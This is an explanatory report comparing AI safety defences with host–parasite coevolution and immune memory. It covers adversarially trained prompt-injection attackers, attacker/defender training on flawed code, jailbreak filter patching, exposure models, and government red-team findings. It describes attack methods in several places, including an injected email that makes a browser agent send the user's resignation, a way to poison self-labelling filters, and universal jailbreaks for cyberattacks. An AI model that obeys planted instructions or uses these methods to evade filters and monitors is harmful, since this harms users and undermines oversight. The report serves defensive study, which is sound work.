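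GPT-5.6 did much better. In the contest scenarios, GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4% of attempts on average, and its success rate had fallen with each model since GPT-5.3. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the attacks that people had written for the original contest. It resisted one difficult class of direct attacks, those in a user's own message, 95.9% of the time, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. OpenAI ran the contest test without the outer protections around its products, which real attackers would also have to get past.

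GPT-5.6 did less well on harder tests. OpenAI trained it on the less successful half of GPT-Red's attacks and held back the more successful half, along with some entire types of task, for testing. GPT-5.6 resisted between half and 89% of the attacks in these tests, depending on the test, though grading errors may account for some of the failures.

Even if each attempt has only a 4% chance of success, an attacker who can easily make many attempts can have a substantial chance of succeeding at least once. That chance grows more slowly than it would if the attempts were independent, because some tasks may resist every attack GPT-Red can devise.

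### Programs that fight their whole ancestry

GPT-Red's training kept attackers versatile by pitting them against varied opponents at the same time. Another way is to keep old opponents in the training. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, tried this with Core War, a 1984 programming game in which small programs share a computer's memory and try to crash each other. A language model wrote new programs and altered existing ones, and the researchers kept those that fought best.

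They first evolved programs against one fixed opponent at a time, using 294 human-written programs as opponents. For 96% of these opponents, at least one evolved program could win or tie. But each evolved program could beat or tie only 28% of the human-written programs on average. Theory predicts this specialisation against a fixed host, but the 96% figure doesn't show it because it combines the results of all the evolved programs.

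In the main experiment, each round's program fought the winners of previous rounds. Over the rounds, the programs did better against human-written opponents they had never faced. Separate runs also converged on similar behaviour, while their code stayed as varied as before. The convergence was weak, and Kumar and colleagues could detect it only by combining 96 runs.

They also varied how many past winners a new program had to face, and counted rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Programs that fought up to ten past winners produced 77% fewer cycles than programs that fought only the most recent one. This is direct evidence that keeping old opponents in the contest can turn something like fluctuating selection into steadier improvement. But programs became more general even when they faced only the latest winner, so older opponents are not essential for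 generality.

### Why a single pair stalls

In *Peer Pressure*, an Amazon study, Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what happens when one attacker and one defender train together. The attacker edits the code of a real application, making a useful change that also hides a known type of security flaw. The defender reviews the edit. The attacker gets a reward only if its code runs, passes its tests, and contains a flaw that a working exploit can trigger in an isolated copy of the application.

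The team scored defenders by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of flawed edits they catch and the share of sound edits they pass. Random guessing would score about 50%.

| How the defender trained | Balanced accuracy on four unfamiliar applications |
|---|---|
| On fixed examples | 59.3% |
| Against a frozen attacker | 60.8% |
| One attacker and one defender, both learning | 61.4% |
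| Four attackers and four defenders, all learning | 64.8% |

A defender trained against a single learning attacker did hardly better than one trained against a frozen attacker. According to Pahwa and colleagues, such a pair collapses onto one strategy, and then neither side learns much more. The defender's training score keeps rising after the attacker has stopped improving, which hides the problem. KataGo's fifth, sixth and eighth defenders had looked strong for the same reason.

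The team kept four models on each side and replaced the weakest every 50 rounds with an altered copy of a better one or a blend of two. The selection rule also favoured models that differed from their peers. Without the replacement and the preference for variety, accuracy fell to 63.6%, and five of twelve runs collapsed instead of one. Biology would predict this because selection needs variation, although even a single model produces varied attempts and can learn from the better ones.

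The attackers' progress in this study is an example of the Red Queen effect. Their success rate at hiding flaws rose from 19% to 37% against the original defender, but stayed at about 14% throughout against the current version of the defender.

The team used the same method to train filters against jailbreaks. On a standard set of prompts, the filter from the four-against-four training let 4.6% of attacks succeed, compared with 8.2% for the filter from single-pair training and 36.0% with no filter. The attackers' success rate against another developer's filter also rose from 12.4% to 27.8%. This supports the worry that improving defences can produce more versatile attackers, at least when the developer trains those attackers itself.

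### Machine and biological time-shift tests

Three of these studies tested attackers and defenders from different times against each other, and all three found the pattern of an arms race.

| Study | Later attackers on earlier defenders | Earlier attackers on later defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Tseng and colleagues (Go) | Attackers usually won | Defenders usually won, given at least 16 visits |
| Wallace and colleagues (prompt injection) | Did better than earlier attackers | Did poorly |
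| Pahwa and colleagues (code review) | Hid more flaws | Hid fewer flaws |

Biological results are more mixed. Some phages and bacteria have kept up arms races for several hundred bacterial generations. But in the worm experiment, the advantage seemed to pass from the bacteria to the worms, and no clear difference remained at the end. The parasites preserved in pond sediment did best against water fleas of their own time, which suggests that types were becoming more and then less common.

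Differences in training probably explain much of the contrast. The training data for KataGo's later defenders still included games from every earlier round, which kept them from forgetting what they had learned. A natural host cannot practise against parasites that its ancestors met, and resistance that reduces the host's fitness in other ways tends to fade once the parasite is gone. The attackers in the Go experiment could still beat old defenders even though their own old games had dropped out of their training data.

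An attack trained against one version of a model does not always beat older versions. Wang and colleagues found that an attack on the latest 2022 version of KataGo worked well on a version from about a quarter of the way through its training, but not on a much earlier one. KataGo had changed between these versions by learning to play Go, with no attacker to respond to. Newer attacks should therefore beat older models most reliably when those models were trained against earlier versions of the same attacker.

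The machine experiments were also short, and nine rounds of Go may not be enough to tell an arms race from a slow cycle.

A more serious limitation is that a time-shift test includes only the attackers in the series. KataGo's ninth defender passed the test against eight earlier attackers, then lost to a new attacker with a different training history. The biological equivalent is a parasite from another region. A time-shift test can show that a defender has improved, but not how many attacks it has not yet faced.

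### Frozen again at release

The defender stops coevolving when its developer releases it. OpenAI, for example, sells GPT-5.6 as a fixed model. Pahwa and colleagues chose one defender from their population and tested it frozen, as it would be after release. Attackers can keep adapting, so the released model is back in the same position as the worms from the freezer.

The headline figure for prompt injection is much better than the one for Go, but the two come from different tests. After GPT-5.6 trained on attacks from GPT-Red, GPT-Red succeeded against it less than 4% of the time. The attackers that KataGo's defenders had trained on also succeeded less than 5% of the time. But those defenders failed when someone trained a further attacker against them, and Wallace and colleagues report no such attempt on GPT-5.6. GPT-Red could revise its drafts during the test, but the Go attackers could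 also consult the defender's network as they played.

Prompt injection may really be easier to defend against. A language model can learn a rule stated in a sentence, such as "do not obey instructions in a web page", and apply it to wording it has never seen. In OpenAI's published examples, GPT-5.6 often identifies the planted text as untrusted in its written reasoning and continues with its task. KataGo has no comparable way to use the advice about rings that a person would give a novice. GPT-5.6 also trained on a far wider range of tasks and attacks than KataGo's defenders, which faced a single line of attackers that all used rings.

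However, Tseng and colleagues chose Go because it looked like an easy case for defense. The attacker can make only legal moves, the defender is superhuman, and one attack was already well understood. By contrast, an AI agent reads emails, web pages, images and code, any of which may contain an attack. GPT-Red had less training on images, long conversations and jailbreaks, so GPT-5.6's results provide the least evidence about those.

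Outsiders would also find it harder to train an attacker against GPT-5.6 than against KataGo. Anyone can download KataGo and play against it in private without limit. GPT-5.6 is available only through OpenAI, which can notice many suspicious queries and close the account. GPT-Red also sometimes saw how likely the defender was to produce each word, which a company can hide from customers. Some of GPT-5.6's advantage may therefore come from secrecy and monitoring, and would be lost if the weights leaked.

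Current evidence suggests that training against an attacker before release can make later attacks harder, but the system still needs to change afterwards. OpenAI has used earlier versions of GPT-Red in training every main model since GPT-5.2 and plans to train stronger attackers against stronger models, so its attackers and defenders continue to coevolve from one release to the next. For Go, Tseng and colleagues suggest going further by updating defences while an attacker is still learning to beat them.

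## Immune memory and what it costs

A vertebrate keeps the genes it was born with, while the microbes that infect it continue to evolve. Bacteria that divide once a day go through more than 25,000 generations in a 70-year human life. In the simple model of a fixed host described earlier, a well-matched parasite took over in 23 generations. Yet most people survive most infections, and those who catch measles rarely catch it again.

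Invertebrates rely more than vertebrates do on having many individuals. *Blurring Borders* explains that a new pathogen kills the susceptible ones, and the species survives through those whose genes make them more resistant. In vertebrates, a similar selection happens among the cells inside one body, and it eliminates cells rather than animals.

### Receptors fixed at birth

*Innate immunity* is the part of the immune system that uses receptors encoded directly in an animal's genes, so it is slow to change. These receptors recognise features that many microbes share and cannot easily do without. The best-studied are the Toll-like receptors, of which humans have ten, according to *Bacterial lipids*. Innate responses take minutes to hours, while a response tailored to a new pathogen takes days to weeks.

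One Toll-like receptor detects flagellin, the protein that forms the whip-like tails many bacteria use to swim. *Distinctive Recognition of Flagellin by Human and Mouse Toll-Like Receptor 5* tested mutated versions of the protein. Most of the mutations impaired swimming to some degree, and every version that still let the bacteria swim also triggered the receptor. The measles vaccine has stayed effective for a similar reason, since mutations that would help the virus escape immunity also tend to impair it.

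A fixed receptor that targets something essential is hard to escape, but some bacteria have escaped it. *Balancing harm and harmony* describes how *Helicobacter pylori*, which causes stomach ulcers, altered its flagellin to avoid detection and could still swim because further mutations made up for the damage.

### Random receptors and selection

Vertebrates also have *adaptive immunity*. Here the genes encode a process for making receptors instead of the receptors themselves, as *Multiple evolutionary routes to immune diversification across animals* puts it. In B cells, the cells that produce antibodies, the process runs like this:

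1. Each developing B cell cuts and rejoins segments of its receptor genes at random, so the body ends up with an enormous variety of receptors.
2. The body eliminates or disables many of the cells whose receptors bind its own tissues.
3. When a microbe arrives, some B cells happen to bind it. They gather with helper T cells in clusters called germinal centres, many of them in the lymph nodes.
4. The B cells divide there, with about one mutation in the receptor per division. Cells that bind the microbe more tightly are more likely to get help from the T cells and divide again. Most of the others die.
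5. Some of the surviving cells become plasma cells, which secrete antibodies, and some become memory cells, which can persist for years.

Biologists call the repeated mutation and selection *affinity maturation*. It often ends after a few dozen rounds, according to *Trade-offs in antibody repertoires to complex antigens*, and can make receptors bind up to 10,000 times as tightly. Selection is less strict than biologists once thought. *Germinal Center Selection and Plasma Cell Differentiation* (Sprumont and Bannard, 2026) reviews evidence that germinal centres keep a wide range of cells, including many that bind less well. These weaker binders can be useful later because they often recognise more variants of the microbe.

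Foreign material alone does not set off an adaptive response. *Living in a Hostile World* recounts that the immunologist Charles Janeway called this his field's "dirty little secret". He proposed that innate receptors must also detect a feature typical of microbes. On this account, the innate layer both attacks microbes and confirms that there is something to attack.

Immune memory mainly saves time. Schnaack and Nourmohammad (2021) compiled measurements of B cell responses in *Optimal evolutionary decision-making to store immune memory*. Memory cells start dividing one to two days earlier than inexperienced cells, and two to three times as many of them respond. Since the cells double every half-day to two days, starting with more of them saves another half-day to three days, for a total lead of about 1.5 to 5 days. A pathogen that doubled every 12 hours would multiply 8-fold in 1.5 days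 and about 1,000-fold in 5 days.

This learning is lost when the animal dies, because offspring do not inherit their parents' receptor mutations. Each generation therefore gives pathogens a new supply of inexperienced hosts. It is unclear why vertebrates came to depend on randomly generated receptors when older defenses were available. *Evolution of thymopoietic microenvironments* suggests two possible explanations, fast-evolving pathogens and the need to live with a richer community of helpful gut microbes.

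### A memory that bacteria inherit

About 40% of bacteria have CRISPR, a form of immune memory that their descendants inherit. When a cell survives a phage attack, its Cas proteins can insert a snippet of the phage's DNA, called a *spacer*, into the cell's DNA. The cell later copies its spacers into RNA, and each copy guides Cas proteins to matching DNA, which they cut.

A bacterium typically stores only a few dozen spacers, although its ancestors probably met thousands of kinds of phage and its genome has room for many more. Bradde, Nourmohammad and colleagues (2019), in *The size of the immune repertoire of bacteria*, attribute this to a limited supply of Cas proteins. Suppose a cell has 1,000 Cas complexes and needs 50 with the right spacer to destroy a phage in time. With 20 spacers, each gets 50 complexes on average. With 200 spacers, each gets only five, so the cell can stop hardly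 any of the phages it has on record. In the model, the best number of spacers for realistic numbers of complexes is 10 to 100, which is about what biologists find.

A larger memory also brings more false alarms. Chen, Mayer and Balasubramanian (2021), in *Heterologous autoimmunity and prokaryotic immune defense*, estimated how often a spacer taken from a phage would match the bacterium's own DNA by accident. For an exact match of 35 letters in a genome of 5 million, the chance is

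5,000,000 / 4^35 ≈ 4 × 10^−15

This chance is negligible, but CRISPR tolerates some mismatches, which helps it catch phages that have mutated slightly. If it tolerates ten, the chance rises to about one in 10,000 per spacer, or about 1% for a cell with 100 spacers.

Longer spacers make accidental matches rarer. If bacteria keep the total risk of such matches roughly constant, those with more spacers should have longer ones. Chen and colleagues predicted that each extra letter should allow about 3.3 times as many spacers. Across 2,577 species, each extra letter was associated with about 2.7 times as many. In another 344 species, which had spacers but had lost the Cas genes, spacer length and number were unrelated, as we would expect if the risk of accidental matches explained the pattern.

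### When memory pays

An animal has a limited number of immune cells to divide among pathogens. *How a well-adapting immune system remembers* (Mayer, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2018) treats this allocation as a forecasting problem, in which every infection is evidence about which pathogens are around. One example in the paper has 100,000 possible pathogens and 40 encounters a year. If all the pathogens were equally common, an animal would meet any given one only once every 2,500 years on average, so memory would be almost useless.

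Memory becomes useful if only a few pathogens are common at any one time. In the example, the effective number of pathogens is 25. As a rule of thumb, the expected harm from an infection in the model falls by about half once an animal has had as many encounters as there are effective pathogens. At 40 encounters a year, that takes about seven and a half months.

Old memories lose their value as the mix of pathogens changes. For an animal with frequent encounters, Mayer and colleagues' best time for memories to fade is roughly

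√(time for the mix to change × effective number of pathogens / encounters per year)

If the mix changes over about 40 years, the example gives √(40 × 25 / 40), or five years. With four times as many encounters, it gives two and a half years, so an animal that gets new evidence faster should rely less on old evidence.

Researchers have also modelled when immune memory is worth maintaining. Graw, Magnus and Regoes (2010), in *Theoretical analysis of the evolution of immune memory*, simulated animals that faced 50 pathogens. Room for more than 20 units of memory brought little further benefit, even when memory placed no burden on the animal. The best variety of memories depended on the chance of catching the same pathogen again, not on how common the pathogen was. Best and Hoyle (2013), in *The evolution of costly acquired immune memory*, found that memory that burdens the host evolves most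 readily in animals with medium or long lives. The diseases that most favour it spread easily and sterilise their hosts but are only moderately deadly, because a host that dies of its first infection can't use the memory.

### Specific or broad

A pathogen that returns has usually changed. Schnaack and Nourmohammad assume that a receptor can bind one target tightly or many targets loosely, but not many targets tightly. In one version of their model, the strength of binding is proportional to

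α × e^(−(αd)²)

Here α is how specific the receptor is, and d is how far the pathogen has changed since the body stored the memory. The table compares the total binding strength of a specific receptor (α = 1) and a broad one (α = 0.5) over one return of the pathogen and over six, assuming the pathogen changes by the same amount each time.

| Change per return | Specific, one return | Broad, one return | Specific, six returns | Broad, six returns |
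|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 5.19 | 2.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 1.27 | 1.49 |
| 1.0 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.64 |

Suppose the burden of storing either memory is 0.7 in the same units. Against the slowest pathogen, the specific memory is worth keeping even for a single return if that return is likely. At a 50% chance, its expected benefit is only about 0.5, which is less than the burden. Against the middle pathogen, the specific memory is better if the pathogen returns once, and the broad memory is better if it returns six times. Against the fastest pathogen, neither memory provides enough benefit to make up for the burden, however often the pathogen returns.

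The full model also includes the time an animal loses when it tries a poor memory before starting a fresh response. On the same scale, the best memory is highly specific when the pathogen changes by less than about 0.2 between infections, and broader when it changes by about 0.2 to 0.6. Above 0.6, the animal does best by starting a fresh response each time. An animal that meets a wide range of pathogens should store both specific and broad memories, because it can't know in advance how fast a new one will change. Real animals seem to do this, since B cells that form early in a response tend to bind loosely and broadly, while those that form later tend to bind tightly and specifically.

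How fast to update is a separate choice. Schnaack, Peliti and Nourmohammad (2021), in *Risk-utility tradeoff shapes memory strategies for evolving patterns*, studied a memory of fixed total size in which each new entry weakens all the old ones by the same fraction. If that fraction is 10%, an entry keeps 12% of its strength after 20 further encounters, but if it is 50%, the entry keeps only about a millionth. Fast updating gives excellent protection against the most recent threat but erases almost all memory of earlier ones.

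### What immunity costs the body

Autoimmune disease, in which the immune system mistakenly and persistently attacks the body's own tissues, is common. *Estimation of prevalence of autoimmune diseases in the United States* puts the number of Americans affected at about 15.4 million, or 4.6%. A German study found 8.6% among people with statutory health insurance in 2022, and a British one found about 10%. The American study covered 105 diseases, far more than the other two, and still got the lowest figure, so the three are probably not comparable. But even the lowest figure is about one person in 22.

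An immune response can also do harm when it has the right target, because inflammation damages healthy tissue nearby, so the strongest possible defence is not the best one. Animals have signals that restrain the response. *Suppressing an Anti-Inflammatory Cytokine Reveals a Strong Age-Dependent Survival Cost in Mice* reports that blocking one of these signals greatly reduced survival, by an amount that depended on the animals' age.

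*The total mass, number, and distribution of immune cells* (Sender, Weiss and colleagues, 2023) estimates that an average person has 1.8 trillion immune cells, weighing about 1.2 kg. The body has to make, feed and replace these cells between infections, and it uses even more energy when it fights one.

Immune memory can also leave people vulnerable when a virus changes. In 1960, the researcher Thomas Francis noticed that people's antibodies often fitted the flu strain they had encountered in childhood better than the one that had just infected them. He called this "original antigenic sin", and most researchers now call it *imprinting*. Schnaack and Nourmohammad give the H1N1 flu that caused the 2009 pandemic as an example of this risk. Some people who had encountered older H1N1 strains as children responded with antibodies that mostly targeted a few parts the old and new strains shared. By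 the winter of 2013–14 the virus had mutated in those parts, and it hit middle-aged people disproportionately hard.

Imprinting is not always harmful. Szuster-Ciesielska (2026), in *Immune Imprinting Across Respiratory Virus Infection, Vaccination, and Passive Immunization*, distinguishes memory that also recognises related viruses, which can protect people, from a bias towards the first virus they met, which generally does not seem to add any further protection. Researchers have often confused the two. *COVID-19 mRNA vaccines* treats as an open question how different a new COVID-19 variant must be before old memory becomes mainly a hindrance.

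Adaptive immunity may also have a drawback that isn't visible in any individual animal. The immunologist Stephen Hedrick argued in 2004 that it favours parasites that are increasingly good at evading immune defences, and that these parasites in turn make adaptive immunity necessary. Similarly, phages that coevolved with bacteria became more versatile.

### Two layers of AI defence

An AI model's trained refusals resemble innate immunity because they are general and slow to change, while the filters around the model can work like adaptive immunity. The biology suggests that a system needs both, because training can't cover every attack in advance, and developers can't build a filter for a new attack until someone notices it.

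False alarms are the counterpart of autoimmunity, and they accumulate as they do in CRISPR. If a developer adds 100 filters that each wrongly block one harmless request in 1,000, and their mistakes are independent, the filters will block 9.5% of harmless requests. The developer can make each filter narrower, but then a slightly reworded attack is more likely to get through. Goodfellow's classifier that refuses exact repeats is the extreme case of a narrow memory. Fable 5's original biology filters were too broad and stopped too much legitimate work.

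A developer could also imitate Janeway's second signal by blocking a request only when two independent detectors flag it. If each detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, the pair will wrongly block only 0.01%. But if each catches 95% of attacks, the pair will catch only about 90%, which may be too few for requests about biological weapons.

In the theoretical study *Learning and organization of memory for evolving patterns*, Schnaack, Peliti and Nourmohammad (2021) trained simple artificial neural networks to recognise patterns that kept changing. A single network had to update quickly to keep up, which made it confuse one pattern with another. Networks divided into specialised compartments did better. This is a reason to give a new kind of attack its own filter instead of repeatedly retraining one filter on everything, though these networks were far simpler than a modern classifier.

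The comparison is weakest in explaining how such a defence becomes safe to run. Vertebrate immunity evolved over hundreds of millions of years, during which animals whose immune systems reacted too weakly or too strongly tended to die young. The resulting safeguards include the removal of self-reactive cells, the need for a second signal and restraints on inflammation, yet autoimmune disease is still common. A defence that updates itself, as Sun and colleagues propose for AI safety in general, starts with none of these checks unless its engineers add them.

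A developer can easily test a new filter before switching it on, by running it on a large sample of harmless conversations and rejecting it if it blocks too many, much as the body removes B cells that bind its own tissues. But the sample will contain only the kinds of harmless request that the developer already knows about. A faulty filter also goes out to every customer in the same update, whereas a faulty immune system harms only one person. And attackers who know that a defence learns from what it blocks can try to mislead it, for instance by mixing ordinary phrases into their attacks until it starts refusing people who use those phrases innocently.

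## Patching the defences around a fixed model

A developer that learns of a new jailbreak can often leave the model's weights alone and change the filters around them. This is *patching*: people at the company decide on a change, test it and release it to customers. A typical patch goes through five steps:

1. Someone notices an attack that works. It may be an employee, a paid tester, an outside researcher or an automatic monitor.
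2. The developer generates variants of the attack, so that the repair will cover more than one wording.
3. The developer retrains a filter on the attack and its variants, or sometimes retrains the model itself.
4. It runs the new version on harmless requests and checks that it doesn't refuse too many of them.
5. It releases the new version.

Retraining a filter takes far less time and computing power than retraining a large model. Patching the model's weights also amounts to releasing a new version, so attackers then face a different fixed model.

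### How long attackers have

A simple model shows how much the speed of these steps matters. Suppose working attacks appear at random, at an average rate of λ per day, and each works for D days until a patch stops it. At any given moment, some attack works if at least one has appeared in the last D days. On average, λD attacks appear in that time. If they appear independently of one another, the chance that none has appeared is exp(−λD). The share of the time during which some attack works is therefore

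1 − exp(−λD)

| Days until a patch stops the attack | Exposure with one new attack a month | Exposure with one new attack a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 13% |
| 3 | 10% | 35% |
| 7 | 21% | 63% |
| 30 | 63% | 99% |

Only the product of λ and D matters, so a developer gains as much from halving the number of new attacks as from patching twice as fast.

The formula assumes that new attacks arrive at a steady rate and that patches work completely. D is measured from when the first attacker has the jailbreak, not from when the developer hears about it, and that gap can be long if the attacker keeps quiet. If D varies between attacks, the formula uses the average. In practice, attacks probably come in bursts, for instance just after a launch. Attacks in a burst overlap, so the system is exposed for less of the time than the formula predicts, but with several holes open at once.

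Exposure also matters more for some harms than for others. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) argues that someone trying to make a biological weapon would probably need repeated help with many steps, so frequent refusals and bans would hinder them. If such a project takes two months and each jailbreak works for three days, the attacker has to keep finding new ones. A thief who needs to hijack an AI assistant only once, to send one payment, can do it before a working attack is patched.

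### Learning from one example

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether a defence could learn to stop a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing one example from it. The models they used are now old, but the method covers most of the steps in patching a defence.

The team protected three language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, with an input filter. They chose six kinds of jailbreak and gave the defence between one and 25 successful examples of each. Another language model then wrote 1,000 imitations of each kind, aimed at different harmful requests. The team compared five ways of using the examples and imitations. Retraining the filter on them and an equal number of harmless requests worked best.

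After retraining on a single example of each kind of attack, the filter cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds by 99.6%. It cut the success rate of altered versions, which it had not seen, by 93.6%. Across the two tests, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time when the filter trained without the imitations, compared with 1.3% when it trained on all of them, even though many of the imitations were poor copies of the original.

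Another of the five methods had a language model write text patterns to match the attacks. It also did well on attacks like the examples, but lost much more of its effect on the altered versions. The text patterns resemble highly specific immune memory, which stops working well when the pathogen changes.

All five methods made the system refuse more harmless requests. The retrained filter had the smallest increase, which Peng and colleagues call minimal. But the test may understate this increase, because its harmless requests came from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations as those used in the retraining.

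The experiment also did not include an adaptive attacker. The altered attacks came from a fixed test set, and nobody tried to beat the retrained filter by studying its responses. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how a developer makes its patches might design attacks around them. They assume that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak after it happens, and they caution against relying on rapid response alone where a single answer could cause great harm.

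### How a filter goes out of date

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how well an unpatched filter keeps detecting jailbreaks. They assembled about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests, dated from February to December 2023, and trained a filter on the first month. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

The team then retrained the filter every week. Each week's filter labelled the new requests as harmful or harmless, and the next version trained on those labels as if they were correct. With the false-alarm rate held at 0.1%, retraining reduced the share of harmful requests that the filter missed from an average of about 4% to 0.3%. Retraining on human labels, which would be very expensive to collect at this scale, did no better.

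The method worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly, so each week's filter still detected nearly all new ones. It also needed enough human-labelled data at the start. When people labelled only the first week's data instead of the first month's, the self-trained filter could not reach a false-alarm rate as low as 0.1%. At a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, it missed 2.7% of jailbreaks with weekly retraining and 4.4% with monthly retraining. A filter retrained on human labels missed only 0.2% on either schedule.

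The most important limit on Piet and colleagues' result is their assumption that the attackers did not know about the filter or did not try to get round it. People wrote the 2023 jailbreaks to defeat commercial chatbots, so the filter went out of date only as a side effect. Attackers targeting the filter would presumably make it fail much sooner. They could also exploit the self-labelling, because whenever the filter misses an attack, it labels the attack harmless, and that label trains the next version to let it through.

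The data probably made the task easier as well. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from a simulation in which the team drew repeatedly from 76 jailbreaks on a public website, favouring those with the most or fastest-rising votes. A jailbreak that appeared one week was therefore likely to appear again with a different harmful request attached.

The retrained filter did much worse on new kinds of attack. It caught only 10% of the successful prompts from one automated attack that was absent from the data, and 14% from another. A separate monitor, built to notice new jailbreaks, caught 51% and 79%. The monitor takes a prompt that has produced a harmful answer, swaps in ten other harmful requests, and checks whether the same trick makes a small model answer those too. It wrongly flags about 1% of harmless requests, so it is better suited to alerting human analysts than to blocking customers. Analysts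 could then add the new jailbreak to the filter's training data.

### What developers have put into service

Anthropic says that by May 2025 it was looking for jailbreaks through a bug bounty and through outside firms paid to watch public forums and black markets, and that it had prepared a range of "rapid response options" for dealing with them. It also stores Fable 5 traffic for 30 days and uses it to study and fix jailbreaks, a policy it says hurts its relations with customers.

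Anthropic has also replaced its filters entirely. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced filters that increased refusals by 0.38%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) introduced a second generation, developed after a study of weaknesses in the first. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the new system, and none found a universal jailbreak that got highly detailed answers to all the target questions about weapons.

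OpenAI has gone further towards finding attacks before anyone else does. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company patches Atlas, a web browser in which ChatGPT can read pages, click and type for the user. OpenAI trained an attacking model to search for prompt injections by testing drafts on a simulated copy of the browser agent and revising them, much as it later did with GPT-Red.

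In one demonstration, an attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

When the attacker finds a new class of attack, OpenAI trains the agent to resist it. OpenAI also uses records of the attacks to improve the monitoring, the agent's safety instructions and other safeguards. In December 2025 it announced that it had sent a retrained model to all Atlas users in response to one such discovery. OpenAI can do this because people use Atlas as a finished product and do not depend on one named set of weights. Anthropic promises never to change the weights behind a model name, so it can patch a named model only by changing the safeguards around it.

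This search lowers λ in the formula, because an attack that OpenAI finds and fixes first never counts as exposure. OpenAI's attacker also has an advantage over outsiders because it can read the agent's private reasoning. However, OpenAI did not publish success rates from before and after the patch or say how long the repair took, so the reduction in exposure is unknown. OpenAI considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and even a fast patch doesn't help a user whose agent has already resigned on their behalf.

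### Repairs after government tests

Government testers have provided some of the few public details on repair times. In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, another OpenAI product that acts for users. At first CAISI thought attackers couldn't use them, but when it combined them with a prompt injection, it could take over the agent's session about half the time. An attacker could then have impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), the company fixed the flaws within one business day.

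Part of this attack relied on ordinary software flaws, which may be why the repair was so quick. A programmer can often find and correct the faulty code, but a filter has no single faulty line, so its developer has to retrain it and then measure whether it has improved.

The UK AI Security Institute's tests of OpenAI's biological safeguards led to both sorts of repair. Between May and August 2025, the Institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports, and the two teams met roughly once a week. OpenAI changed the product's engineering, corrected how it enforced its policies, and trained its classifiers further. Some of the flaws were configuration gaps that let harmful material enter or leave without passing through a filter. By the end, the Institute needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and its attempts set off so many warnings that an ordinary user would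 probably have lost their account.

### Patches that stop too little

A patch can stop the reported attack but leave the underlying weakness in place, as KataGo's developer found when attackers returned with slightly different rings. The exposure formula can account for this. Suppose each patch takes three days, and that with probability q the attackers immediately have a variant that gets past it. Each time they do, the developer has to start again, so the attack survives for an average of 3/(1 − q) days.

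If half of all patches fail in this way, the average rises to six days, and with one new attack a month the exposure rises from 10% to 18%. If nine in ten fail, the average rises to 30 days and the exposure to 63%. At that failure rate, a developer that patches in three days but usually too narrowly is no better protected than one that takes a month and gets it right the first time.

Testing of GPT-5.6 suggests that q can be high for skilled attackers. In every round of testing before the July 2026 launch, the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one, but the Institute expected further testing to find similar ones. Unlike real attackers, though, the testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, and they saw at once how the filters had classified each attempt.

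OpenAI had also spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours, or about 80 years on a single chip, searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. The best one it found barely affected the model's skill. With blocking turned off, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10% of the tasks, and after further patching it succeeded on none. The patch stopped this known attack, but the result doesn't show whether it would stop a variant.

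The Institute's earlier universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports. OpenAI produced a patch, but a configuration problem prevented the Institute from verifying it, according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*.

### Patches that break something else

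Fable 5's suspension in June 2026 shows how a hurried repair can disrupt service. The jailbreak that led to it came from Amazon researchers, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and the US government responded by barring foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. This ended the exposure immediately but left customers without the model for 19 days.

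The classifier that Anthropic added before restoring access flags more harmless requests during routine programming, and the technique it blocks helped attackers very little, by Anthropic's account. Anthropic found that many less capable models could identify the same software flaws, and that all eight models it tested could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of the flaws. The company has an obvious interest in playing down the incident, but anyone with access to those models can check its claim.

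Anthropic has since drafted a scale from 0 to 4 for deciding how urgently to respond to jailbreaks for cyberattacks. The criteria are much like those the Frontier Model Forum later proposed, but also include how easily an attacker can find the jailbreak. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools would get a 0 regardless of the other criteria. The grade can go up if the developer has no quick fix. The jailbreak that took Fable 5 off the market would presumably have scored close to 0.

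An update to a model can cause a *regression*, meaning that it makes something worse that used to work. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, wrongly refused 1.1% of harmless biology requests, down from 8.3% for GPT-5.5. But its rate of unsafe answers to the most dangerous biology requests rose from 4.2% to 5.7%. The test covered the model without its filters, which may catch many of those answers. Training a model to accept more harmless requests can easily make it accept some harmful ones too.

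Developers can guard against regressions by keeping old attacks and trying them on every new version. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds as well as new automated attacks. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on a set of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra was a new model, so this kind of improvement had to wait for a release.

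### Getting a report to the developer

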